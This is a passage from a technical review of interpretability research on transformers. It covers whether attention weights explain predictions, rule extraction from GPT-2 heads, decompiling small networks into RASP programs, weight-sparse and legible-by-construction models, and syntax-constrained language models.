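Attention weights alone don't distinguish between the following two networks, which use invented numbers. In the first, the recurrent network has spread its prediction over the whole text, so every word's vector has a score of −4.6 and any set of attention weights gives σ(−4.6) = 0.01. In the second, "waste" has a score of −9.2 and every other word has a score of 0. If "waste" gets half the attention, the output is again 0.01, but if that attention moves to "was", the output becomes σ(0) = 0.5.

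An attention weight therefore shows which position the head draws on, but not what information is stored there or how the network uses it. In a recurrent network, the vector at "was" may already contain information about "waste". Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing caused the weak correlations, and the network without mixing gave better results, which supports this explanation.

Mixing also happens in a transformer, where every layer after the first receives vectors that earlier layers have already combined. But Jain and Wallace's figures come from networks with a single attention layer, so they don't measure how often attention weights are misleading in a transformer.

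### Must the alternative come from a trained network?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the interventions. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, and no trained network produced those weights. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping a single output number almost unchanged, which makes its success unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

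Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, by training networks that gave every word the same weight. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. Where attention adds so little, altering it should have little effect, so those datasets can't settle the dispute. They also trained eight networks with different random seeds. For patients without diabetes, the attention already varied a lot between seeds, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

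Their next experiment tested whether attention weights contain useful information outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple model that processes each word without context and combines the words in fixed proportions taken from another source. One source was an adversary, a complete network trained to make nearly the same predictions as the original but with different attention weights.

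| Source of the proportions | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The scores are F1. The original attention was more useful than the weights the simple model learned itself, so it contains information about which words matter. The adversary's attention did worse than equal weights on both film datasets. But on the anaemia task it was as useful as the original, so at least one task allowed two different attention patterns that were equally informative.

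The adversary was also more constrained than Jain and Wallace's search, because one set of trained weights had to work for every text, and the alternatives it found were less extreme. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not produce different attention patterns. This might reflect the training method, but it fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that a yes-or-no output leaves attention unusually free to vary.

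Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention can be informative about words, while Jain and Wallace showed that a heatmap does not establish why a network gave a particular answer. These results are compatible because a generally informative word may have little effect on a single prediction. Anyone using attention as a faithful explanation therefore has to test it on their own network and task.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the dispute as part of the field's history and compares it to earlier debates about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that affect a prediction. More recently, some researchers have studied how the attention pattern arises from the information at each position, which makes it possible to describe a head by a rule that covers many inputs instead of by a heatmap for one.

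### Turning GPT-2's attention heads into rules

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The group includes the three designers of Transformer Programs, but this time they started from a network that had not been constrained to be readable.

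The entries of the vectors inside GPT-2 have no labels, so Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to rebuild a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A feature is active when its weight is above zero. For example, one feature might be active on the word "If". The dictionary for the inputs to each layer had 24,576 features, and each attention head had its own dictionary of 2,048 output features.

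They describe each output feature using two scores, both calculated from the head's trained matrices:

- The attention score of features *q* and *k* is (*W*_Q *d*(*q*)) · (*W*_K *d*(*k*)), where *d* is a feature's direction and *W*_Q and *W*_K are the query and key matrices. A high score means that a position with feature *q* gives more attention to positions with feature *k*.
- The value score of feature *k* is (*W*_V *d*(*k*)) · *u*, where *W*_V is the value matrix and *u* is the direction used to detect the output feature. A positive score means that drawing on *k* makes the output feature more active, and a negative score means the opposite.

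The attention score describes where the head takes information from, and the value score describes how that information affects the output feature. A heatmap shows only the combined result of the attention scores on one input.

One output feature of a head in the first layer is active in "If that's his attitude, then" and "If you want to take the risk, then". "If" has a value score of 0.139, and its attention score with "then" is 0.132. When "then" comes after "If", the positive attention score means that the head attends to "If", and the positive value score means that this activates the feature. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues write the rule as "[If] … [then]" and call it a skip-gram rule because any number of words may come between the two.

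A second kind of rule describes an exception. For example, another first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", unless "twitter" also appears.

| Earlier token | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The position of "com" attends more to "twitter" than to "://", so "twitter" draws attention away from "://" while contributing almost nothing itself. Suppose, with invented percentages, that without "twitter", "://" receives 60% of the attention and contributes 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.071. If "twitter" is present and takes 40%, leaving "://" with 20%, the two together contribute 0.2 × 0.119 − 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.021. This is an absence rule, because the feature depends on a word *not* being there.

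Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Here, those texts would suggest "web addresses", and researchers could easily miss the exception because texts containing "twitter" would not be among them.

Counting rules arise when several occurrences of a word add up, or when words that promote a feature compete with words that suppress it. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues found only a few examples. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times.

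### How well the rules fit

The 24,576 input features form about 604 million possible pairs, so Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues had to narrow the search. For each output feature, they took the 100 input features with the highest value scores, and for each of those, the 100 features with the highest attention scores. They then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs, either by the product of the two scores or by how much each pair affected the output feature on sample texts. Their description predicts that the output feature is active if any chosen pair occurs in the text.

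They report that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the features well. Later layers needed more rules and had a worse fit, perhaps partly because they combine information from several earlier words. Later layers also receive the output of feed-forward blocks, which these rules ignore, so only first-layer rules translate directly into words.

The test was easy, as Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge. Half of the test cases were the texts that activated the feature most strongly out of 50,000, and the other half were random texts in which the feature was completely inactive. Few of the texts resembled the strong examples without activating the feature. A rule that responded to every "then", with or without an earlier "If", would pass most of the inactive cases because few random positions contain "then".

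Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive cases also makes precision higher than it would be on ordinary text. Suppose a rule catches every active case and wrongly responds to 2% of inactive ones. In a balanced test, 98% of its positive predictions are correct. If the feature is active at only one position in a thousand, about 5% of its positive predictions are correct.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues count a feature as having an absence rule if some other input feature attracts more attention than the key in the feature's best rule and has a negative value score. They give inconsistent figures for how common these rules are. For the first layer they give both "over a fourth" and "over a third", and elsewhere they write that the majority of skip-gram features have one. In an appendix, they chart the share for each layer and report that it grows in higher layers. This could reconcile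 a majority overall with a smaller share in the first layer, but it doesn't explain the two different first-layer figures.

The criterion is also quite loose, since one suitable feature among 24,576 is enough, however rarely it occurs. In practice, between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the interfering feature. An intervention confirmed the effect in the first layer. Placing an interfering word at the start of a text made the output feature less active, and further copies of the word reduced its activity more.

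The number of rules alone is a problem for an auditor. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. With 2,048 features per head and 100 rules per feature, a full description would contain about 29 million rules and still leave out the feed-forward blocks. The rules also predict when an output feature is active but don't describe what the feature makes the model write. They are more useful for narrow questions, such as which words can switch off a particular feature.

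### Rewriting a whole network as a program

Small transformers trained on a single task can be analysed more completely. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues translate the entire network into a program and then delete the parts the program doesn't need. The networks resemble GPT-2 but have only one, two or four layers.

The programs are in D-RASP, a version of RASP that averages with softmax as a real transformer does. As in RASP, they start from the tokens and their positions. A transformer adds the vectors for these together, but multiplying out the matrices can separate the sum. Each route that information can take through the network then gets its own variable. For a network with one layer and one head, this produces a 13-line program. Four lines describe attention, because the query and the key can each depend on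 the token or on the position.

Layer normalisation, the rescaling step that Tracr left out, gets in the way. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ(*x*). That divisor depends on all the entries together, so the contributions of different routes no longer simply add up. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues replace it with a constant:

*γ* (*x* − *x̄*) / σ(*x*) + *β* becomes *γ*′ (*x* − *x̄*) + *β*,

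where *γ*, *γ*′ and *β* don't depend on the input. If this replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the network.

The full program is usually far too long to read. For one network with four layers and four heads per layer, trained to find the most frequent token in a string, the program has 16,201,616 lines. To shorten it, the method adds an adjustable gate to each connection. A closed gate replaces the information on that connection with a learned constant. Training adjusts the gates to leave as few connections as possible while keeping the output close to the original network's. To save memory, training removes large groups of lines first and then smaller ones.

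For the most-frequent-token network, three lines were left:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits = project(a1)
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

The first line averages over all positions equally to get the proportion of each token. For A B A C A, the proportions of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The second line turns these into scores, so A gets the highest. A one-layer network trained on the same task produced an equivalent program, although its full translation had only 56 lines.

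The method then tries to replace each remaining matrix with a simple named operation, such as "the key equals the query". When none fits, as happened with sorting, a person has to read the matrix. Given 10 15 4 9, the network must write 4 9 10 15 and then an end marker. Its attention matrix favours tokens slightly larger than the current one. At the separator after the input, the program selects the smallest number, 4. From 4 it selects the next number up, 9, then 10, then 15. No number in the input is larger than 15, so the attention spreads over many tokens, and a later step converts this spread into the end marker.

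Across all the extracted programs, named operations replaced 34% of the attention matrices, 30% of the output matrices and 19% of the feed-forward operations. So although the programs are short, understanding them often requires studying tables of numbers.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues accept a program if, on at least 90% of inputs, its predictions match the network's at every scored position. A program could pass this test and still miss a fault as rare as the histogram network's, which appeared on 42 of 335,922 inputs (about 0.01%). An extracted D-RASP program is good evidence about the network's usual method, but properties proved of the program may not hold for the network.

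### Which networks yielded programs

The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The table shows the best network for each algorithmic task.

| Task | Accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Short program found? |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token, more common of two bits, sorting, counting | Over 99% | Yes |
| Copying strings with no repeated token, forwards or backwards | Over 99% | Yes |
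| Copying strings in which no pair of neighbours repeats | Over 99% | Yes |
| Three interleaved majority problems | 98% | Yes |
| PARITY | 63% | No |
| Copying strings with repeated tokens | 0% | No |
| Binary addition | 0% | No |

For copying without repeated tokens, the extracted program finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. Researchers working on length generalisation had proposed this method.

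The results for the 17 formal languages were less clear-cut. Fourteen networks generalised to longer inputs, and nine of those yielded programs. The three that did not generalise yielded none. The formal languages are weak evidence by themselves because the numbers are so small. If nine successes were distributed at random among the 17 networks, all three non-generalising networks would be without one about 8% of the time.

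The link is stronger on the algorithmic tasks, where Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also examined other architectures and networks saved during training. Extraction succeeded exactly when accuracy at lengths 101–150 was at least 90%. This supports the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when they implement a short RASP program.

Across random seeds, generalisation and successful program extraction did not always occur together. Of ten networks trained on the interleaved majority task, none generalised but two yielded programs. All ten networks trained to copy strings without repeated neighbours generalised, but only seven yielded programs. The extracted programs were often alike. Ten networks trained to identify the most frequent token had seven different patterns of remaining connections but yielded only one distinct program.

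### Does a failed extraction mean there is no program?

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues regard the failures as a scientific finding about networks that don't generalise, not as a fault of the method. But in their main results, nearly all the failures occurred when they replaced layer normalisation with a simpler version. A network might carry out a short algorithm that depends on the original normalisation, which the method would miss. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it is uncommon.

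Some of their own results suggest that it does happen. Several of the formal languages consist of correctly nested brackets with a maximum depth. Extraction worked for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 and produced variants of one counting algorithm. It failed for a depth of 3, although that network scored 100% on longer inputs. Since short programs exist for depths 2 and 4, one presumably exists for 3 as well, so the failure probably comes from the method or from how that network learned the task.

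The same doubt applies to networks saved during training. After 1,400 training steps, one copying network answered 99.2% of inputs at lengths 51–100 correctly and 81% at lengths 101–150, but it yielded no program, although the finished network yielded one. The earlier network may have combined a short algorithm with other computations, or it may already have had the algorithm in a form that still relied on layer normalisation. The published tests can't distinguish these possibilities.

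The researchers also tested six networks that were almost perfect at the training lengths but failed on much longer inputs, requiring a program to match each network only up to length 50. Three now yielded programs, so a network can have a short program for familiar lengths and still fail to generalise. For the other three, the simplified normalisation eliminated nearly all agreement even at familiar lengths.

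Another result supports the researchers' interpretation. When they repeated the first stage of pruning with the original layer normalisation in place, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. This makes a short program less likely, though this stage removes whole connections between components and doesn't search for programs. Two of the algorithmic failures have a simpler explanation. The PARITY and addition networks had not fully mastered even the training lengths, and the addition network solved only half of those inputs.

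A successful extraction is more informative than a failed one because it produces a short program that usually gives the same answers as the network. A failure shows only that this method, with this assumption about normalisation, did not find such a program.

### Simplified models can part from the original

Another risk of replacing a network with something simpler is that the replacement may behave differently on new kinds of input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on bracket languages and code completion, then simplified the networks' internal vectors by reducing their dimensions or grouping similar ones. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on familiar kinds of input but less closely on systematically different ones. In some cases only the original generalised, while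 in others the simplified version did better.

An auditor could therefore be wrong in either direction about unfamiliar inputs. For example, the three programs that matched their networks only up to length 50 no longer described them on longer inputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues reduce this risk in their main experiments by requiring agreement up to length 150, three times the training length. The rules for GPT-2 have had no comparable test, because Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues evaluated them on text from the collection they had used to train the sparse autoencoders.

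### Inspecting one part at a time

Even without any simplification, a single component can give a false impression of the whole network. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved for bracket languages of limited depth that one layer's attention pattern can be almost random while the network still gives correct answers. Their experiments showed that ordinary training also reaches very different solutions to the same task. The pattern in one head, whether sensible or strange, is therefore weak evidence about whether the network uses a particular algorithm.

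The bracket programs of Huang, Bakalova and colleagues show how other parts can compensate. For a maximum depth of 4, the network attends equally to all tokens so far, which gives it the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. After the start marker and "(()", these are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A later step subtracts the closing share from the opening share and compares the result with the start marker's share. Here both are 1/4, so one bracket is still open, and the network may close it or open another but may not end the string.

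For depths 2 and 12, the networks gave opening and closing brackets different amounts of attention. Suppose a network gave each opening bracket twice as much as any other token. In the same example, the shares would be 4/6 for the opening brackets, 1/6 for the closing bracket and 1/6 for the marker, so there would seem to be three open brackets. If the later step halves the opening share before subtracting, the difference is 1/6, which equals the marker's share and gives the correct answer of one. Someone who examined only the attention would think that the network overcounts opening brackets, and someone who examined only the later step would think that it undercounts them.

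## Language models constrained to be readable or syntactic

The bracket networks were hard to understand one part at a time because their parts could compensate for one another. A network with far fewer connections should be easier to trace from end to end. Several groups have built such constraints into models that predict real code or text, some to make the models readable to people and others to make them follow the grammar of a language.

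### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly every weight is zero. They wanted to reduce superposition, the hypothesised tendency of ordinary networks to represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A network has less opportunity to do this when each neuron has only a few connections.

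The models resemble GPT-2 and predict the next token of Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training still calculates an update for every zeroed weight, so a weight returns if its update is large enough. The models start out dense and usually reach their final sparsity halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

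One dense component remains, a table that scores every possible next token given only the current one. The table is easy to read, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it must close a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it must continue a variable name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string.

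For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit is a set of nodes, such as single neurons or single entries of a query, key or value, together with the nonzero weights (edges) that connect them. They gave each node an on/off gate and trained the gates to solve the task with as few nodes as possible, using a method related to the straight-through estimator. Nodes switched off were fixed at their average value over the training text. Most circuits had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token.

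The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Switching off only a circuit's nodes in the sparse model severely impaired its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works in two steps:

1. The first feed-forward block computes two numbers at each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
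2. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. The last token therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

As an invented example, suppose the opening mark has an attention score of 5 and 20 other tokens each have a score of 0. The mark then gets 88% of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head's output is 0.88 or −0.88. Here a person can state why the head attends to a position and what it copies from there, which an attention heatmap does not show.

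The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its four main components to the rest of the network. Some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others also respond to other things.

### Counting brackets, and losing count

In a second task, the model must close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all tokens so far. A second head writes two brackets if this average exceeds a fixed threshold.

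Gao and colleagues realised that a circuit that averages opening brackets over tokens, instead of counting them, can misjudge nesting because the average also depends on length. For example, a flat list with one opening bracket among 20 tokens has an average of 0.05, and a nested list of the same length with two has an average of 0.10, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. But a nested list with two opening brackets among 60 tokens has an average of only 0.033, so the circuit should mistake it for a flat list. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the circuit mistake the list for a nested one.

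Both predictions were correct for the complete model as well as the circuit. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so the fault did not come from sparse training.

The bracket networks that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues decompiled also relied on averages, but compared them with the start marker's share of the attention. Both shrink at the same rate as the text grows, so the comparison stays valid at any length, whereas a fixed threshold can fail on longer text. Sparse training made it possible to find this fault by reading the circuit, but it did not give the model an inductive bias towards the solution that works on longer lists.

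### Are the circuits faithful?

The bracket circuit is less self-contained than it looks in its diagram. Gao and colleagues reduced it to seven nodes and four edges by removing parts they considered redundant and rescaling others to compensate. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. They think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without already knowing the task. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted, and chose those three because they looked simple.

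The search method scores a circuit on how well it solves the task rather than on how closely it reproduces the full model's answers, including its mistakes, so it can find a set of nodes that does the task in a way the full model does not. Fixing the unused nodes at their average values is also a fairly lenient test. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant value with values the node takes on other texts, and swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass it.

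*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results and presented evidence that the pruned circuits do not match the models' true computations. The bracket circuit is the least vulnerable to this criticism because it correctly predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs. A small circuit that has made no such prediction could be plausible without being faithful.

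### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit describes what a group of weights does in one task, but the same weights may do other things in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead looked for a short description of when a single weight matters in any text.

They set one weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model then read the passages containing those predictions and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions in Python, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". A good description has to cover all the places where the weight matters and no others.

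Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the description applies brings the loss back to within 0.0001 of the original, which recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it only where the description does not apply recovers 20%. The description's score is the smaller of 90% and 80% (100% − 20%), which is 80%. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a score of at least 75% and a description that applied to no more than half of all tokens.

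They tested nonzero weights from the feed-forward blocks of four models. The last column counts only weights whose descriptions reliably passed on ten more text samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, on ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
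| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. The reliable rates are safer to use.

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero and need no explanation. If the rate found in the sample holds for the other weights, about 1.8% of all the sparse model's weights remain unexplained, compared with 98.5% in the dense model. That 1.8% is still most of the sparse model's nonzero weights.

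The descriptions are also quite limited, since most check for particular tokens and few depend on tokens more than two or three positions away. They predict when a weight affects the output but not what it contributes. The choice of language model changed the success rates by up to 30 percentage points but never changed the ranking of the four models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the descriptions only on text from the same kind of source as the text used to write them, so the results don't show whether the descriptions hold for unfamiliar inputs.

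### What sparsity costs

At a fixed total size, a model with fewer nonzero weights has smaller circuits but predicts code less accurately. Gao and colleagues could improve both circuit size and accuracy by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant, since each neuron then has fewer connections. But they found it difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

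Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. On an Nvidia H100, the units that multiply these blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else. Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware could not close the gap, because it would need extra space for the wiring between arbitrary positions. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the cost of training "terrible" and says that having to train a new model is a downside they accept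 to get clean circuits.

A sparse model could be used to explain a dense model that needs less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its internal vectors and those of an existing dense model. They changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect, and the researchers call this work preliminary.

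In a less drastic approach, described by Barez and colleagues, researchers fine-tuned an existing language model so that each attention head attended to only a few tokens, and its performance stayed close to the original. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the feed-forward neurons of language models are as sparse as the features from sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons directly to trace circuits. If that holds widely, special training may be less necessary than the superposition hypothesis implies.

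### Attention values between zero and one

A network constrained to be readable can sometimes still carry information in an unreadable form. Barez and colleagues describe an early activation function that made neurons compete, so that a few strong ones suppressed the rest. This gave more neurons a single clear meaning, but the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of concepts at low strength, which layer normalisation later amplified.

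Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, tries to block a similar escape. In an ordinary attention head, the numbers in a value vector can be of any size. A penalty on large values achieves little, because the network can shrink the values and enlarge the next matrix to compensate. Oskin therefore passes every value through a sigmoid, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1:

*v* = σ(*W*_V *x*).

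A person can then read each entry, which Oskin calls a channel, as a measure of how strongly some feature is present at a token. The matrix that maps the head's output back into the residual stream is unrestricted. Oskin first tried to constrain that output instead, by tying it to the vocabulary, but the heads then produced the same output for every input.

A second version, the Boolean head, computes two such numbers, *a* and *b*, and combines them into *ab* ("*a* and *b*") and *a*(1 − *b*) ("*a* and not *b*"). With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, the results are 0.18 and 0.72.

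Two optional penalties encourage clear decisions. The sparsity penalty is proportional to *v* and pushes every value towards 0. The crispness penalty is proportional to *v*(1 − *v*), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each value towards the nearer of the two. Single values became most selective with both penalties when every head used them. In Boolean heads, the two penalties together pushed *a* and *b* so low that they were almost never on.

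### How Oskin judged legibility

Oskin's main measure is computed without human readers. A channel counts as selective if its value varies across tokens (a variance of at least 0.003) and lies within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on more than half of them. The abstract reports that 44% to 62% of channels are selective in five designs with 125 million parameters each. Across all the combinations of designs and penalties that Oskin lists, the range is 38% to 62%.

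This measure tests whether a channel switches clearly between on and off, not whether the switching is meaningful. A channel that was fully on at a random 1% of tokens and off at the rest would have a variance of 0.0099 and count as selective. Ordinary heads have no score for comparison because their values have no fixed minimum or maximum.

Oskin also looked at which tokens most strongly activated a sample of selective channels. One channel responded to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", and another to "everyone", "users" and "politicians". About half of the sampled channels had a clear meaning. If that proportion holds for all selective channels, and 60% of channels are selective, a person could name the meaning of roughly 30% of all channels.

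### Is the quality really equal?

Oskin says the models perform as well as an ordinary transformer. The tests were LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), BLiMP (identifying the grammatical sentence in a pair) and ARC-Easy (answering school science questions). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Selective channels | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | BLiMP | ARC-Easy |
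|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | – | 25.4% | 109.4 | 80.7% | 41.2% |
| All values bounded, sparsity penalty | 44% | 21.4% | 189.6 | 79.1% | 38.3% |
| All values bounded, both penalties | 59% | 23.1% | 146.2 | 80.3% | 37.9% |
| All heads Boolean, crispness penalty | 56% | 23.7% | 144.4 | 80.4% | 38.5% |

The BLiMP scores were close, but when every head was constrained, LAMBADA perplexity rose by 18% to 92%, depending on the design and the penalties. Models with half their heads unconstrained usually did better. Four of those six had higher LAMBADA accuracy than the ordinary transformer, though by less than two percentage points.

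Oskin regards the lower ARC-Easy scores as noise. All 27 constrained models in the paper scored below the ordinary transformer, which suggests that the constraints reduce accuracy, but one lucky run of the ordinary transformer could also explain the pattern because every comparison uses that same run. Oskin trained each model with only one random seed and at only one size, and acknowledges that this is too little to rank models with similar scores.

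Oskin also built a combined model with Boolean attention and feed-forward blocks made partly of named logical operations. After a second pass through the data, the ordinary transformer scored slightly higher on LAMBADA accuracy (27.5% against at most 26.4%) and BLiMP (82.3% against at most 80.9%), and had a lower perplexity (78.1 against at least 94.6). With one seed, these gaps are also inconclusive, but they don't support the idea that the model became readable without any loss in performance.

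### What a reader can see in the combined model

Only 30% to 35% of the attention channels in the combined model were selective, and 64% to 69% were nearly constant. Almost all the selective channels were in the deeper layers. Oskin suggests that the feed-forward blocks had taken over the simpler work of the shallow layers. Oskin also kept at least half of the feed-forward units conventional to stabilise training. At most 25% of the named operations' inputs were selective.

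Oskin interprets one prediction by tracing the predicted word's score to parts of the model. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", the model predicted "worst", and about three quarters of that word's score came from attention heads and named feed-forward units. Two large contributions came from a unit that promotes superlatives such as "most" and "best" and a unit that promotes "not" and "less".

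Naming a unit's operation does not always explain its effect. The superlative unit computes "*a* and not *b*", but both *a* and *b* respond to determiners (words like "the"). This logical form is clear but does not explain why the result should promote superlatives. As in the audit of Transformer Programs, the scores leave out indirect effects.

### Models with built-in syntax

Another group of language models uses the phrase structure of sentences, mainly to generalise better. In *Transformer Grammars*, Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write each sentence together with its structure. For "the blue bird sings", the sequence is

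(S (NP the blue bird NP) (VP sings VP) S),

where S marks a sentence, NP a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase. The network is a transformer with special restrictions on attention:

1. When the model closes a phrase, that position may attend only to the parts of the phrase. It compresses them into one vector.
2. Later positions can't attend to the words inside the closed phrase. They have access only to its vector.
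3. To choose the next word or bracket, the model attends to the vectors of closed phrases and to the parts of phrases that are still open.

In "the keys to the cabinet are", the word before the verb is singular but the subject is plural. An ordinary transformer can attend directly to "cabinet" and may predict "is". A Transformer Grammar compresses the whole subject into one vector before it reaches the verb, so it can no longer attend directly to "cabinet", though it must still learn to store in that vector that the subject is plural.

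Sartran and colleagues report that their model had lower perplexity than strong baselines on single sentences and did better on tests of syntax. Its perplexity was worse on whole documents, which they attribute to compressing each earlier sentence into one vector. This compression helps with agreement but discards details that later sentences need.

*Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a milder constraint. For each new word, the model predicts how it attaches to the phrases so far and records how deeply each earlier word is nested. Attention can use these depths, for example to skip a closed phrase, but every word remains accessible. Murty and colleagues report that the model has similar perplexity to ordinary transformers and much better syntactic generalisation, and that it needs three to five times less data to reach the same syntactic performance.

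*Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2024) leaves the architecture unchanged and adds a term to the training loss that encourages the model's internal vectors to reflect phrase boundaries. After training, the model runs as an ordinary transformer and needs no parser. Syntactic test scores rose by up to 9.5 points, and perplexity on out-of-distribution text fell by up to 10%. The regularized models outperformed standard ones after training on less than half as much data.

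### Do the gains last at larger scale?

A syntactic bias should help most when data are scarce, since a model trained on enough text may learn the same structure without it. The evidence from larger models is encouraging but limited. Murty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (about 350 million parameters) with their layers and improved its results on several text classification tasks. Nandi and colleagues continued the training of Sheared Llama (more than a billion parameters) and improved its syntactic generalisation. But both experiments started from models that had already learned a great deal without the constraint.

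*Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers* (Hu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) is a better test because it trained a syntactic model from scratch on nine billion tokens. The model also learned phrase structure without a parser, whereas the other three methods learned from the output of an automatic parser. Hu and colleagues report that it outperformed a GPT-2 of similar size on tests of both understanding and generation. This shows that the benefit can persist well beyond the small datasets of the earlier work. The result doesn't settle whether it would persist in current systems, which are far larger than any of these models.

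### Readability and generalisation compared

Researchers have mostly tested readable and syntactic models for different things. Gao and colleagues and Oskin measured how small or decisive a model's parts were. Their main tests used familiar kinds of text or general benchmarks, and the clearest out-of-distribution result was a failure on long lists. Studies of syntactic models measured generalisation directly, but they mainly reported scores and did not audit the computation behind them.

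An auditor could still learn something from a Transformer Grammar's tree, because the attention restrictions force information to follow it. The auditor knows which route information takes out of a closed phrase, but not what the phrase's vector contains. In a model with Pushdown Layers, the displayed depths may influence attention only slightly, so the auditor would have to change them and see whether the predictions change. A tree-regularised model displays no tree when it runs.

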